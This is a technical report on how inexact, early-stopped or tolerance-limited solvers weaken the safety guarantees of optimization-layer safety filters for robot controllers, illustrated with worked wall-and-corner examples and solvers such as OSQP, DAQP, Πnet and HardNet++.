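# How inexact solvers and real-time limits weaken the safety guarantees of optimization layers

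## What does an optimization layer guarantee, and under what conditions?

An optimization layer is a part of a controller or neural network whose output is the solution of an optimization problem. Engineers often use one as a safety filter at the end of a learned controller for a robot, drone or electric motor. The network computes an action from the machine's current state, and if that action violates any safety constraint, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies them all.

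Write $x$ for the state, $u_{\text{net}}$ for the network's proposal and $K(x)$ for the set of feasible actions, meaning the actions that satisfy every constraint in state $x$. The filter then computes

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in K(x).$$

If linear inequalities describe $K(x)$, this is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. The relevant QPs are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

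This arrangement is appealing because an engineer can prove the filter safe without knowing anything about the network that precedes it. But the proof assumes that the solver returns a feasible solution on time. A real controller applies whatever the solver has produced by the end of the control period, which is the time between two successive commands to the actuators.

### From network layers to safety filters

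Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, made a QP a layer of a neural network. The forward pass solves the QP. The backward pass differentiates the conditions that hold at its solution, so training can adjust the weights in front of the layer and even the constraints themselves. Their solver handled batches of small QPs on a graphics processor more than 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. In one demonstration, a network learned 4×4 Sudoku from solved examples, without the rules; safety was not yet the aim. CvxpyLayer extended the idea to general convex constraints in 2019, according to *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025). *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists many later descendants, from new projection methods to repair steps for nonlinear constraints.

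A policy trained through an optimization layer can depend entirely on that layer for safety. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a policy to fly a quadrotor through a vertical loop whose top lay above a forbidden ceiling at 3 m. Every decision passed through a QP with four variables and 110 inequalities. With the layer in place, all 10,000 evaluation episodes were safe. When they removed it after training, safety fell to 0%. Adding the layer only after training also gave 100% safety, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the policy was trained through it.

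### The barrier filter and a robot in front of a wall

The constraints in the filter must limit how the machine approaches danger, because being safe at this instant is not enough. A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 100 km/h satisfies every constraint on its position, but it cannot stop in time. Engineers often write these constraints using a control barrier function (CBF).

A CBF is a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative where the system is safe and negative elsewhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, worked with systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. In its simplest version their barrier condition is

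$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. Solving the inequality gives $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which never becomes negative. (The general version replaces $\gamma h$ with any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero.) The filter built on this condition is

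$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{net}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma\,h(x), \quad u \in \mathcal U,$$

where $\mathcal U$ holds the actions that the actuators can deliver. Since $u$ enters the barrier condition linearly, the problem is a QP whenever linear inequalities describe $\mathcal U$.

Take a robot at distance $d$ from a wall that commands its speed $u$ toward the wall directly. Then $\dot d = -u$. With $h = d$ the barrier condition reads $-u \ge -\gamma d$, or

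$$u \le \gamma d.$$

If γ is 1 per second and the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, the speed limit is 0.5 m/s. If the network outputs 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, but it leaves an output of 0.3 m/s unchanged. A robot that followed the limit continuously would be $d(t) = 0.5\,e^{-t}$ metres from the wall after $t$ seconds, so it would never touch it.

This problem doesn't need a solver, because the answer is the smaller of $u_{\text{net}}$ and $\gamma d$. The filter always has a closed-form solution when there is a single barrier constraint and no other limits, and *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives it for moving obstacles. Solvers are needed for several obstacles, for actuator limits that interact, or for the 110 inequalities of the quadrotor. They also have to be fast. Ames and colleagues report that QP-based controllers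 have run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars at 200 Hz to 1 kHz, which leaves 1 to 5 milliseconds for everything in one control period.

### Feasibility makes the action safe, optimality keeps the correction small

In the wall example, the optimal answer is 0.5 m/s, but driving at 0.4 m/s, standing still, and backing away are also feasible. These alternatives keep the robot off the wall too, but it makes less progress toward its goal. An answer of 0.51 m/s is much closer to the optimum than 0.4 m/s, but it violates the constraint. The direction of a solver's error therefore matters more than its size. Whenever the filter has to intervene, the nearest feasible action lies exactly on the boundary of the feasible set, so there is no slack to absorb an error in the unsafe direction.

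Ames and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz continuous controller whose actions satisfy the barrier condition keeps the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a state that starts in the set stays in it. The proof does not depend on the cost function, but it does require Lipschitz continuity, so the action must change at a bounded rate as the state changes. The exact solution of a single-constraint filter has this property when the functions in it are smooth enough. A rule that picked feasible actions haphazardly might jump between them, and the theorem would then not apply. Choosing the optimal action can therefore provide the required continuity as well as keep the correction small, though other rules can also provide that continuity.

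A similar result exists for model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs at every control period, applies the first and plans again. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows that a suboptimal solution can still ensure that a feasible plan exists at the next step. This result requires the demanding extra assumption that, from every state the constraints allow, some input keeps the next state within the constraints whatever the disturbance.

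Even an exact solution guarantees little besides safety. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a safety filter can destroy the stability of a good nominal controller. It can create new resting points far from the goal, so a robot could stop permanently in front of an obstacle and still satisfy the safety guarantee.

### The predictive safety filter and its shifted plan

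A valid $h$ is easy to write down for a robot and a wall. For a machine with many interacting constraints it may be very hard to find. A predictive safety filter avoids the search by planning: it accepts an action only if a safe plan can follow it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced such a filter for nonlinear systems under the control of a reinforcement learner. In the notation of the tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, slightly simplified, the filter solves

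$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ & \|u_0-u_{\text{net}}\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\ \ & x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\\
& x_i \in \mathcal X, \quad u_i \in \mathcal U, \qquad i = 0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_N \in \mathcal S_f .
\end{aligned}$$

The model $f$ maps the state and action of one period to the state of the next, $N$ is the number of periods in the plan, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the sets of allowed states and actions. The terminal set $\mathcal S_f$ is a region in which a simple known controller $\kappa$ can keep the machine forever without violating a constraint. It can be small, such as the states near standstill. The filter applies $u_0$, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again one period later. If the dynamics are linear and linear inequalities define all three sets, the problem is a QP. With nonlinear dynamics, it is in general nonconvex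 and much harder to solve.

The guarantee rests on recursive feasibility: if the problem has a feasible plan now, it will have one at the next period too. The proof constructs that next plan explicitly. Let $(u_0^\star,\dots,u_{N-1}^\star)$ be the present plan and $x_1^\star,\dots,x_N^\star$ the states it leads through. The controller applies $u_0^\star$. If the model is exact, the machine arrives at precisely $x_1^\star$. Now drop the used input and append one from the terminal controller:

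$$(u_1^\star,\ \dots,\ u_{N-1}^\star,\ \kappa(x_N^\star)).$$

This is the shifted plan. Its inputs up to $u_{N-1}^\star$ take the system through states from the old plan, which already satisfy the constraints, to $x_N^\star$ in the terminal set. From there, κ satisfies the constraints and keeps the state in the terminal set for one more step. So the shifted plan is feasible, and by induction some feasible plan exists in every later period. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the same construction for a quadrotor.

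Give the wall robot imperfect brakes to see this in numbers. Let the control period be 0.1 s, and let the speed fall by at most 1 m/s from one period to the next. The terminal set is standing still anywhere in front of the wall, and the terminal controller commands zero. At 0.5 m the network proposes 2 m/s. The three-step plan of 2, 1 and 0 m/s covers 0.2 m, then 0.1 m, then nothing, and leaves the robot at rest 0.2 m from the wall. The filter accepts 2 m/s. One period later the robot is 0.3 m away and the shifted plan is 1, 0, 0. (The barrier filter with γ = 1 per second cut the same proposal to 0.5 m/s, because its condition takes no account of the ability to brake later.)

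The controller can obtain the shifted plan without solving an optimization problem. The plan is usually not the best one, since it ignores what the network proposes next, but safety requires only feasibility. Even so, many treatments use it only in proofs. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes its candidate plan as a proof device, which a controller does not necessarily implement. With disturbances, the machine does not arrive exactly where the plan expected, so the stored inputs can't be reused unchanged. The candidate then has to start from the newly measured state and correct its inputs by feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the induction to learned models by planning with sets of possible states, but this requires further assumptions about the terminal controller.

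In the original filter, Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal controller only to keep the constraints satisfied, not to keep the state in the terminal set. The full-length problem can therefore become infeasible even if it was feasible one period earlier. When this happens, their algorithm solves for a plan one step shorter, for which the tail of the old plan is feasible without an added step. If necessary, it keeps shortening the plan until the state reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

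### What a solver does in one iteration

Beyond closed-form cases, a solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step. A general form of the QP is

$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac12 z^{\top}Pz + q^{\top}z \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le Cz \le b,$$

where $z$ holds the action, or all inputs and states of a plan. At the solution the constraints hold, and every constraint has a multiplier that measures how hard it pushes against the cost. A constraint with room to spare has multiplier zero. Stellato, Banjac and colleagues (2017), in *OSQP*, divide the methods for finding such a point into active-set methods, interior-point methods and first-order methods, and operator splitting is the kind of first-order method that they use themselves.

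An active-set method keeps a guess of which constraints hold with equality at the solution. In each iteration it treats those constraints as equations, ignores the others and solves the linear system. If the step toward that point runs into a constraint outside the guess, the method adds it. If a constraint's multiplier has the wrong sign, removing the constraint allows a better feasible point, so the method drops it. On the wall problem, the method starts with an empty guess, computes 2 m/s, meets the limit at 0.5 m/s and adds that limit; the next iteration confirms that 0.5 m/s is optimal. A good guess from the previous control period saves many iterations. In the worst case, though, the method may have to try every combination of constraints, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

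Interior-point methods give each inequality a slack, which is its distance from the limit, keep all slacks and multipliers positive, and drive the product of each pair toward zero, so they don't have to guess which inequalities hold with equality. Amos and Kolter describe one iteration of the version in OptNet. The solver first computes the residuals, the amounts by which the current point fails the constraints and the optimality conditions. It then solves a linear system for a direction that would remove all residuals at once if the conditions were linear. A second solve with the same matrix corrects for their nonlinearity and keeps the products of slack and multiplier from shrinking unevenly. The solver adds the two directions and moves along the sum by a suitable step. Because the matrix contains the current slacks and multipliers, the solver has to factorize it again in every iteration,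 which takes most of the time. The methods perform well across a wide range of problems, but Stellato and colleagues note that they benefit little from a good starting point.

Operator splitting breaks the QP into two easy problems that share a variable. OSQP, the solver of Stellato and colleagues, keeps a separate copy $w$ of the constrained quantities $Cz$. Each iteration first solves a linear system that minimizes the cost plus a penalty for moving far from the current point, subject to $Cz = w$ but ignoring the limits. It then clips the copy to the interval between $a$ and $b$, and finally adjusts the multipliers in proportion to the remaining difference between $Cz$ and $w$. On the wall problem, starting from zero with a penalty weight of 1 and leaving out the minor terms, the linear step gives an action of 1 m/s and clipping gives a copy of 0.5 m/s. The copy respects the limit from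 the first iteration on, but the action $z$, which the motors receive, agrees with the copy only as the number of iterations goes to infinity.

Each of these iterations takes little computation. The matrix in OSQP's linear system stays the same in almost every iteration, so the solver can reuse one factorization for many iterations and, after factorizing, can run without division. Other first-order methods need only matrix–vector products and projections. *πMPC* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of first-order methods on industrial controllers to their simple code, which is easier to verify and maintain.

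### The conditions

If the machine starts in a safe state, the optimization layer keeps it safe under the conditions below. For the predictive filter, a feasible initial plan must also exist. The guarantee also requires a correct model and state estimate, which the rest of this report assumes.

1. A feasible point exists. Safety constraints and actuator limits can contradict each other, and then no solver can help. If the wall robot could not drive slower than 0.6 m/s, its QP at 0.5 m would have no feasible point. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that settle the question in advance for whole regions of states, for linear systems with linear safety functions. In a predictive filter the shifted plan settles it.

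2. The solver finds such a point. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, project the output of a network onto its constraints by operator splitting, and state openly that a finite number of iterations need not end inside the constraint set. Their layer satisfies the equality constraints exactly after any number of iterations, while the inequalities hold only approximately.

3. The arithmetic preserves it. A processor keeps a limited number of digits, and an answer that sits exactly on a limit, as 0.5 m/s does, can end up on the wrong side of it after rounding.

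4. It arrives in time. An electric drive may leave very little of it: Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, had 150 microseconds per control period on a motor at Bosch. They worked out the solution of their QP offline as an explicit formula, which took at most 28.04 microseconds to evaluate. Where no such bound exists, the controller needs a fallback, an action to apply when the layer returns nothing certified, that is, nothing shown to be feasible beforehand.

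5. It remains valid until the next command. The barrier condition holds at the instant of the measurement, but the motors hold the command for a whole control period while the robot moves on and the limit shrinks, which is the subject of sampled-data safety.

Safety theorems tend to prove that a feasible point exists and assume many of the other conditions safety depends on. Yun and colleagues' filter always has a feasible point because their backup policy's action satisfies the constraints. Their safety proof assumes that the dynamics are known, the constraints are enforced exactly and the control rate is fast enough. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation alongside their exact formulation for tighter time limits, but state that the formal safety guarantees apply to the exact formulation.

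## What comes out if the solver is stopped early?

Truncation means stopping a solver after a fixed number of iterations or a fixed time, whether or not it has converged. Some methods satisfy the constraints at every iteration and continue only to improve the objective. Others satisfy them only at the end, so their truncated results can be unsafe.

A robot driving into a corner shows the difference. It commands velocities $u_1$ and $u_2$ toward two perpendicular walls, which are 0.5 m and 0.3 m away. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier conditions are $u_1 \le 0.5$ and $u_2 \le 0.3$. The network's proposed action is (2, 2) m/s, and the nearest feasible action is (0.5, 0.3) m/s.

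### Active-set methods

A primal active-set method moves from one feasible point to another. Suppose it starts at standstill, (0, 0), and moves toward (2, 2). It reaches the second wall's limit at (0.3, 0.3), then follows that limit to (0.5, 0.3), where it finishes. Whenever the deadline stops the solver, the robot gets a safe action, though it may be slower than necessary.

The difficulty is finding a feasible start. Standing still is an obvious choice for the corner robot, but a predictive filter needs a whole plan that obeys the dynamics and ends in the terminal set. Without such a plan, the solver must first search for a feasible point, and if the deadline arrives during that search, the controller has nothing usable. *OpenSQP* (2025) notes that this first phase can take as much computation as the optimization itself. In *Primal and dual active-set methods for convex quadratic programming*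 (2015), the primal solver needed no such search on many test problems, but the search took 17 of 46 iterations on one problem and 5 of 8 on another.

A dual active-set method, by contrast, typically starts from the unconstrained solution, which in a safety filter is the network's unfiltered proposal. Arnström, Bemporad and Axehill (2021) describe such a solver, DAQP, in *A Dual Active-Set Solver for Embedded Quadratic Programming Using Recursive LDL' Updates*. Like a primal method, DAQP keeps a guess of which constraints hold with equality, but it adds whichever constraint the current point violates most. In the corner, the proposal (2, 2) exceeds the limits by 1.5 and 1.7 m/s, so the solver adds the second limit and moves to (2, 0.3). If the deadline falls here, the robot drives toward the first wall at four times the permitted speed. One more iteration would have given (0.5, 0.3).

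DAQP finds no feasible action until it reaches the solution, and more careful programming can't change that. Whenever it checks feasibility, its current point already meets every other optimality condition, so the first point that passes the check is the solution. Until then, the objective value rises toward the optimum from below, and only an infeasible action can have a lower value than the best feasible one.

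Dual methods are nevertheless attractive for real-time control because they are fast. On control problems for a simulated aircraft, Arnström and colleagues measured lower worst-case solution times for DAQP than for four other solvers, though they expect interior-point and splitting solvers to be faster on large problems. A dual solver may therefore miss its deadline less often than a primal one, but have no safe solution to return when it does. In the same paper, an older solver, QPNNLS, was stopped at its limit of 250 iterations on some badly conditioned random problems with 25 variables and 100 constraints, and returned no solution within the feasibility tolerance.

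### Interior-point and splitting methods

Interior-point solvers keep every slack positive, which sounds as if every constraint had room to spare. In many of them, however, the slack is a separate variable that matches the true distance from the limit only at convergence. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, a solver for large batches of QPs on graphics processors, write the constraint $Gz \le h$ as $Gz - h + s = 0$ with $s \ge 0$. Call the left side of that equation the residual $r$. Then

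$$Gz - h = r - s,$$

so the constraint holds exactly when the residual is no larger than the slack. At an action of 2 m/s, a limit of 0.5 m/s and a slack of 1, the residual is 2.5 and the action is 1.5 m/s too fast, although the slack is comfortably positive. For a constraint that holds with equality at the solution, both $r$ and $s$ shrink toward zero, and in general nothing fixes which of them is smaller when the solver stops. Other interior-point methods start strictly inside the constraints and stay there, but they need a feasible start.

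Interior-point solvers usually converge in a few iterations, so an iteration limit affects only a minority of problems. Song and colleagues compared their solver with QPAX, another interior-point solver for graphics processors, on motion problems for a humanoid robot. In a batch of 16,384 problems, QPAX reached its iteration limit on 56, and on 215 when the robot had hands, even though its tolerance was looser than that of their solver. A test on a few hundred problems could easily miss failures this rare.

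Operator splitting approaches the limit gradually, and in the one-wall example of the previous section it does so from the unsafe side. Continuing that calculation by hand gives actions of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 m/s, against a limit of 0.5 m/s. From the second iteration on, the action after $k$ iterations is

$$u_k = 0.5 + \frac{u_{\text{net}}}{2^k},$$

with $u_{\text{net}} = 2$. The excess halves every time but never reaches zero. After ten iterations the robot is still 2 mm/s too fast.

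The solver's clipped copy of the action obeys the limit from the first iteration. If the constraints are simple bounds on each component of the action, the controller can send this copy to the motors. In general, though, the copy holds one number per constraint, and before convergence there may be no single action that produces all of these numbers.

One common kind of filter doesn't need to be stopped early, because it can be solved exactly in a bounded number of steps. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) covers filters with a single barrier constraint, separate bounds on each of $n$ inputs and a diagonal cost. Its procedure finds the exact solution after at most $2n$ events in which an input reaches or leaves a bound, or eight for a quadrotor with four rotor thrusts. The paper also points out that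 the convergence tests of general-purpose solvers don't directly bound the number of steps or distinguish a solver failure from a problem with no feasible point.

### Why a fixed iteration cap fails in some geometries

How fast a method approaches feasibility can depend heavily on the angles at which the constraints meet. The simplest example is two lines that cross at an angle θ, where the task is to find the crossing point. Alternating projection moves to the nearest point on one line, then to the nearest point on the other, and repeats. Start on the second line at distance $e$ from the crossing. The nearest point on the first line lies at distance $e\cos\theta$ from the crossing, and the step back to the second line multiplies by $\cos\theta$ again. One full sweep therefore gives

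$$e_{\text{new}} = e\cos^2\theta .$$

A thousandfold reduction takes $\ln 1000 / (-2\ln\cos\theta)$ sweeps.

| Angle between the lines | Error remaining after one sweep | Sweeps for a thousandfold reduction | Error remaining after 50 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 50% | 10 | practically none |
| 10° | 97.0% | 226 | 22% |
| 5° | 99.2% | 906 | 68% |
| 1° | 99.97% | about 22,700 | 98% |

For small angles, the number of sweeps needed grows as $1/\theta^2$. A cap of 50 sweeps is more than enough at 45 degrees but nearly useless at 5. If an engineer chooses the cap by testing typical problems, the cap will fail on unusual ones, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal this.

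Inequalities often take fewer projections to satisfy than lines do. If two limits leave a wide wedge of feasible actions, the solver reaches it in at most two projections. The solver still zigzags slowly when the wedge is thin and the starting point lies beyond its tip, or when an inequality meets an equality, such as the model's dynamics, at a small angle.

Many splitting methods, including the one in Πnet below, build on the Douglas–Rachford algorithm rather than plain alternating projection. Bauschke, Bello Cruz and colleagues (2013), in *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas–Rachford algorithm for subspaces*, work out the same two lines for it. Each step multiplies the algorithm's internal variable by $\cos\theta$ and rotates it by θ. The output is the projection of that variable onto one line. Starting on this line at distance 1 from the crossing, the output after $n$ steps has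 the error

$$\cos^n\theta\,\lvert\cos(n\theta)\rvert .$$

At 10 degrees the ninth step gives an error of exactly zero, because cos 90° = 0. The tenth gives 0.15 and the eighteenth 0.76, so a controller with time for eighteen steps would do far worse than one with time for nine. Bauschke and colleagues call this "rippling", and it means that the latest result is not necessarily the best one. Rippling can also help. In their experiments with random subspaces of a 50-dimensional space, Douglas–Rachford generally needed fewer iterations than alternating projection when the angle was below about 6 degrees, although its internal variable converges more slowly.

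### Πnet satisfies the equalities exactly and the inequalities in the limit

Πnet, the projection layer of Grontas and colleagues, shows what truncation does inside a neural network. The network produces a raw output $y_{\text{raw}}$, and the layer looks for the nearest point $y$ with $Ey = q$ and $l \le Cy \le u$. It introduces a copy $y_{\text{aux}}$ of $Cy$ and splits the constraints into two sets:

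- $\mathcal A$ contains the pairs $(y, y_{\text{aux}})$ with $Ey = q$ and $y_{\text{aux}} = Cy$.
- $\mathcal K$ contains the pairs with $l \le y_{\text{aux}} \le u$.

Projecting onto either set alone takes only a formula. An iteration updates three vectors, each with a first part for $y$ and a second part for the copy:

$$\begin{aligned}
z_{k+1} &= \Pi_{\mathcal A}(s_k),\\
t_{k+1} &= \begin{bmatrix} \dfrac{2z_{k+1,1}-s_{k,1}+2\sigma\, y_{\text{raw}}}{1+2\sigma} \\[2mm] \operatorname{clip}\big(2z_{k+1,2}-s_{k,2},\; l,\; u\big)\end{bmatrix},\\
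s_{k+1} &= s_k + \omega\,(t_{k+1}-z_{k+1}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line projects onto $\mathcal A$. The second reflects the result, pulls the first part toward the network's output and clips the second part to its limits. The third moves the internal variable $s$ by a multiple of the difference between $t$ and $z$. The numbers σ and ω affect how fast the iteration converges but not the point it converges to.

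After $K$ iterations the layer returns the first part of $z_K$. Because $z_K$ is a projection onto $\mathcal A$, it satisfies $Ey = q$ for any $K$. But only $t$ has been clipped, and $z$ and $t$ agree only in the limit. If the equalities are the dynamics of a predictive filter, a truncated Πnet returns a plan that the modelled machine would follow exactly, but that may exceed a speed limit or cross a boundary.

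By Grontas and colleagues' own account, the layer's output is guaranteed to lie in the constraint set only in the limit, although they call the layer "feasible-by-design" and write that its output always lies in the set. With enough iterations, a finite run can get arbitrarily close to the true projection. For linear constraints, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, but that factor can be very close to one, as in the example of the crossing lines.

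In practice the violations were small. By default, the layer ran for the same number of iterations in training and testing, and a tuning routine selected this number from 50, 100 and so on up to 400. It selected 50 for benchmark problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. A solution was acceptable if no constraint was off by more than 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of optimal, and Πnet met both thresholds by a clear margin. On a small planning task, the solutions to all 1,000 test cases satisfied the constraints to within 0.001.

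The choice of 50 iterations also depended on first rescaling the rows and columns of the constraint matrix to similar sizes, which changes the angles between constraints. Without this step, the same tuning routine chose 350 iterations, and even then the violations were larger.

These results are good evidence for problems like the tested ones, but they don't bound the violation on a new problem. The tuning routine checked 150 problems, using random points in place of the network's outputs. Within each benchmark, the constraint matrices stayed fixed and only the right-hand side of the equalities changed. In a barrier filter, the constraint coefficients depend on the robot's state, so the robot may at any time reach a state where the solver needs far more than 50 iterations.

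### HardNet++ and the meaning of exponential decay

Πnet requires convex constraints, which excludes staying outside an obstacle. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle nonlinear constraints by linearizing them at the current output $y_k$ and taking a damped step:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J_k^{\top}\big(J_kJ_k^{\top}+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1} r(y_k).$$

Here $r$ lists the constraint violations, with zeros for satisfied constraints, $J_k$ contains the derivatives of all constraints, and ε sets the damping. Unlike a projection, the procedure looks for any feasible point, not necessarily the nearest one.

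The authors prove that the squared violation $V(y)=\tfrac12\|r(y)\|^2$ decays exponentially:

$$V(y_k) \le \big(1-2\mu\,c(\varepsilon)\big)^k\, V(y_0), \qquad c(\varepsilon)=\min\Big\{\tfrac1\varepsilon-\tfrac{L}{2\varepsilon^2},\ \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon+G^2}-\tfrac{L}{2(\varepsilon+G^2)^2}\Big\}.$$

The result requires that a feasible point exists, that the gradient of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, that the constraints change at a rate of at most $G$, and that $\varepsilon > L/2$. It also requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu V$ for some $\mu > 0$. This rules out points where a constraint is violated but no direction gives a first-order improvement. If we consider only the obstacle constraint, the centre of an elliptical obstacle is such a point, because the constraint's derivative is zero there.

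Exponential convergence can still be slow. For the two crossing lines, with each constraint measuring the distance from its line, $\mu = 1-\cos\theta$. With $\varepsilon = L$, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the violation within about 100 iterations at 45 degrees, but within about 2,400 at 10 degrees. To derive a safe iteration count from the theorem, an engineer would need a lower bound on $\mu$ over all the problems the controller might have to solve.

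Goertzen and colleagues tested the HardNet++ layer on a planning problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints, in which a wheeled robot drives around an ellipse. They ran 500 iterations per problem for 100 starting states. The largest remaining errors were 0.058 in the dynamics, 0.0099 in the input limits and 0.0057 in the obstacle constraint. The average dynamics error was 0.0013. DC3, a competing method, satisfied the dynamics exactly but violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066. In the closed-loop run shown in the paper, the HardNet++ controller avoids the obstacle.

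The theorem probably doesn't cover this experiment, which uses ε = 0.3. In the dynamics constraints as written, successive positions have coefficients 1 and −1. This alone makes $L$ at least 2, so the theorem needs ε above 1 unless the software rescales the constraints. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may well converge anyway, but the evidence for using 500 iterations would then come from the 100 test cases rather than the proof.

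When stopped early, HardNet++ and Πnet also leave errors in different constraints. In a predictive filter, an error in the dynamics constraints means that the robot will not follow the plan even if the model is perfect. Each predicted step can add to the discrepancy, so the robot may hit an obstacle that the plan avoids.

### Training with one iteration count and deploying with another

An optimization layer has to supply gradients as well as actions, and stopping the solver early changes both. In the one-wall example, the exact filter returns 0.5 m/s whether the network proposes 2 or 10 m/s, so the derivative of the output with respect to the proposal is zero. After three iterations, splitting returns $0.5 + u_{\text{net}}/8$, which has a derivative of 1/8.

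There are two common ways to compute the gradient. Unrolling differentiates through the iterations that the solver actually performed and gives 1/8. Implicit differentiation, the method of OptNet, treats the solver as converged and gives zero if its own inputs are accurate. Each can cause trouble if the deployed layer runs for fewer iterations than the layer in training:

- With unrolling, a network that earns reward for speed can learn to propose 10 m/s because an eighth of any increase gets through. The three-iteration layer then outputs 1.75 m/s. With two iterations it outputs 3 m/s.
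- With implicit differentiation through a converged layer, the gradient gives the network no reason to prefer a proposal of 2 m/s to one of 10. The difference is invisible in training, but a deployed layer that stops after two iterations turns the two proposals into 1 and 3 m/s.

Πnet uses implicit differentiation, but evaluates formulas that hold at the limit at its last iterate $s_K$. Grontas and colleagues compared the resulting gradients with numerical differences on two problem instances and found close agreement. They ran 200 forward iterations, four times as many as in their main setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about gradients from a layer that stops early. When every solve converges, the choice of solver seems to matter little for learning. Song and colleagues trained the cost weights of a quadrotor controller with five solvers, each of which reached its specified tolerance.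 The training curves nearly coincided, and the position error fell from 187 to 55 mm with every solver.

Training with few solver iterations can work if deployment uses enough. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) trained several versions of a wind-data generator, each through a projection unrolled for a different number of iterations, then tested them all with the same number. Training with two iterations instead of one sharply reduced the constraint violation, and training with four brought it down to the level of the training data. More than four gave no consistent improvement, though the experiment used only one random seed.

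For a controller with a deadline, the more important case is when deployment allows fewer iterations than training. Grontas and colleagues trained Πnet with 50 iterations and tested it with both more and fewer. More iterations reduced the violations and left the cost unchanged. Slightly fewer were often acceptable, with larger violations but about the same cost. With only two iterations, the cost also worsened because the output was no longer close to the projection used in training.

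## How much harm do tolerances and rounding errors do?

Even a solver that has time to finish returns an approximate answer, because it stops and reports success once its residuals fall below a tolerance. In the one-wall example, it may report success at 0.505 m/s although the limit is 0.5 m/s.

### What the residuals measure

For the problem of minimizing $\tfrac12 z^\top Pz + q^\top z$ subject to $Az = b$ and $Cz \le d$, *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) defines three numbers. With multipliers λ for the equalities and μ for the inequalities, they are

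$$\begin{aligned}
r_p &= \max\big(\|Az-b\|_\infty,\ \|[Cz-d]_+\|_\infty\big),\\
r_d &= \|Pz+q+A^\top\lambda+C^\top\mu\|_\infty,\\
r_g &= |z^\top Pz+q^\top z+b^\top\lambda+d^\top\mu| .
\end{aligned}$$

The primal residual $r_p$ is the largest violation of any constraint. The dual residual $r_d$ measures how far the gradient of the cost and the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, are from cancelling. The duality gap $r_g$ is the difference between the cost at the current point and the optimal cost estimated from the multipliers. All three are zero at the solution.

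Only the primal residual matters for safety. Take the wall problem with cost $\tfrac12(u-2)^2$ and limit $u \le 0.5$, and choose the multiplier that makes the dual residual zero:

| Action (m/s) | Multiplier | Primal residual | Dual residual | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 1.495 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The action of 0.4 m/s is safe but has by far the largest gap. *PIQP* (2023), which describes an interior-point solver, warns that a solver that ignores the gap can return poor solutions. Another solver, ProxQP, leaves the gap test off by default, according to its documentation. In a safety filter, omitting this test risks a needlessly large correction but not a collision.

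Some programs instead stop when two successive iterates barely differ. A solver that is far from the solution but moving slowly also passes this test, because the test doesn't measure constraint violation. In the earlier example of two lines that cross at an angle θ, one sweep of alternating projection from a distance $e$ from the crossing point moves the point by $e\sin^2\theta$, while its distance from the other line is $e\sin\theta$. When the change has shrunk to δ, the violation is still about $\delta/\sin\theta$, which is 11 times the change at 5 degrees and 57 times at 1 degree.

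### Absolute, relative and scaled tolerances

Stellato and colleagues stop OSQP when the primal residual satisfies

$$\|Cz-w\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\max\big(\|Cz\|_\infty,\|w\|_\infty\big)$$

and the dual residual passes a similar test. Here $w$ is the clipped copy of $Cz$. Since the copy obeys every limit, the left side bounds the constraint violation. The absolute tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$ is a fixed number, while the relative part grows with the numbers in the problem.

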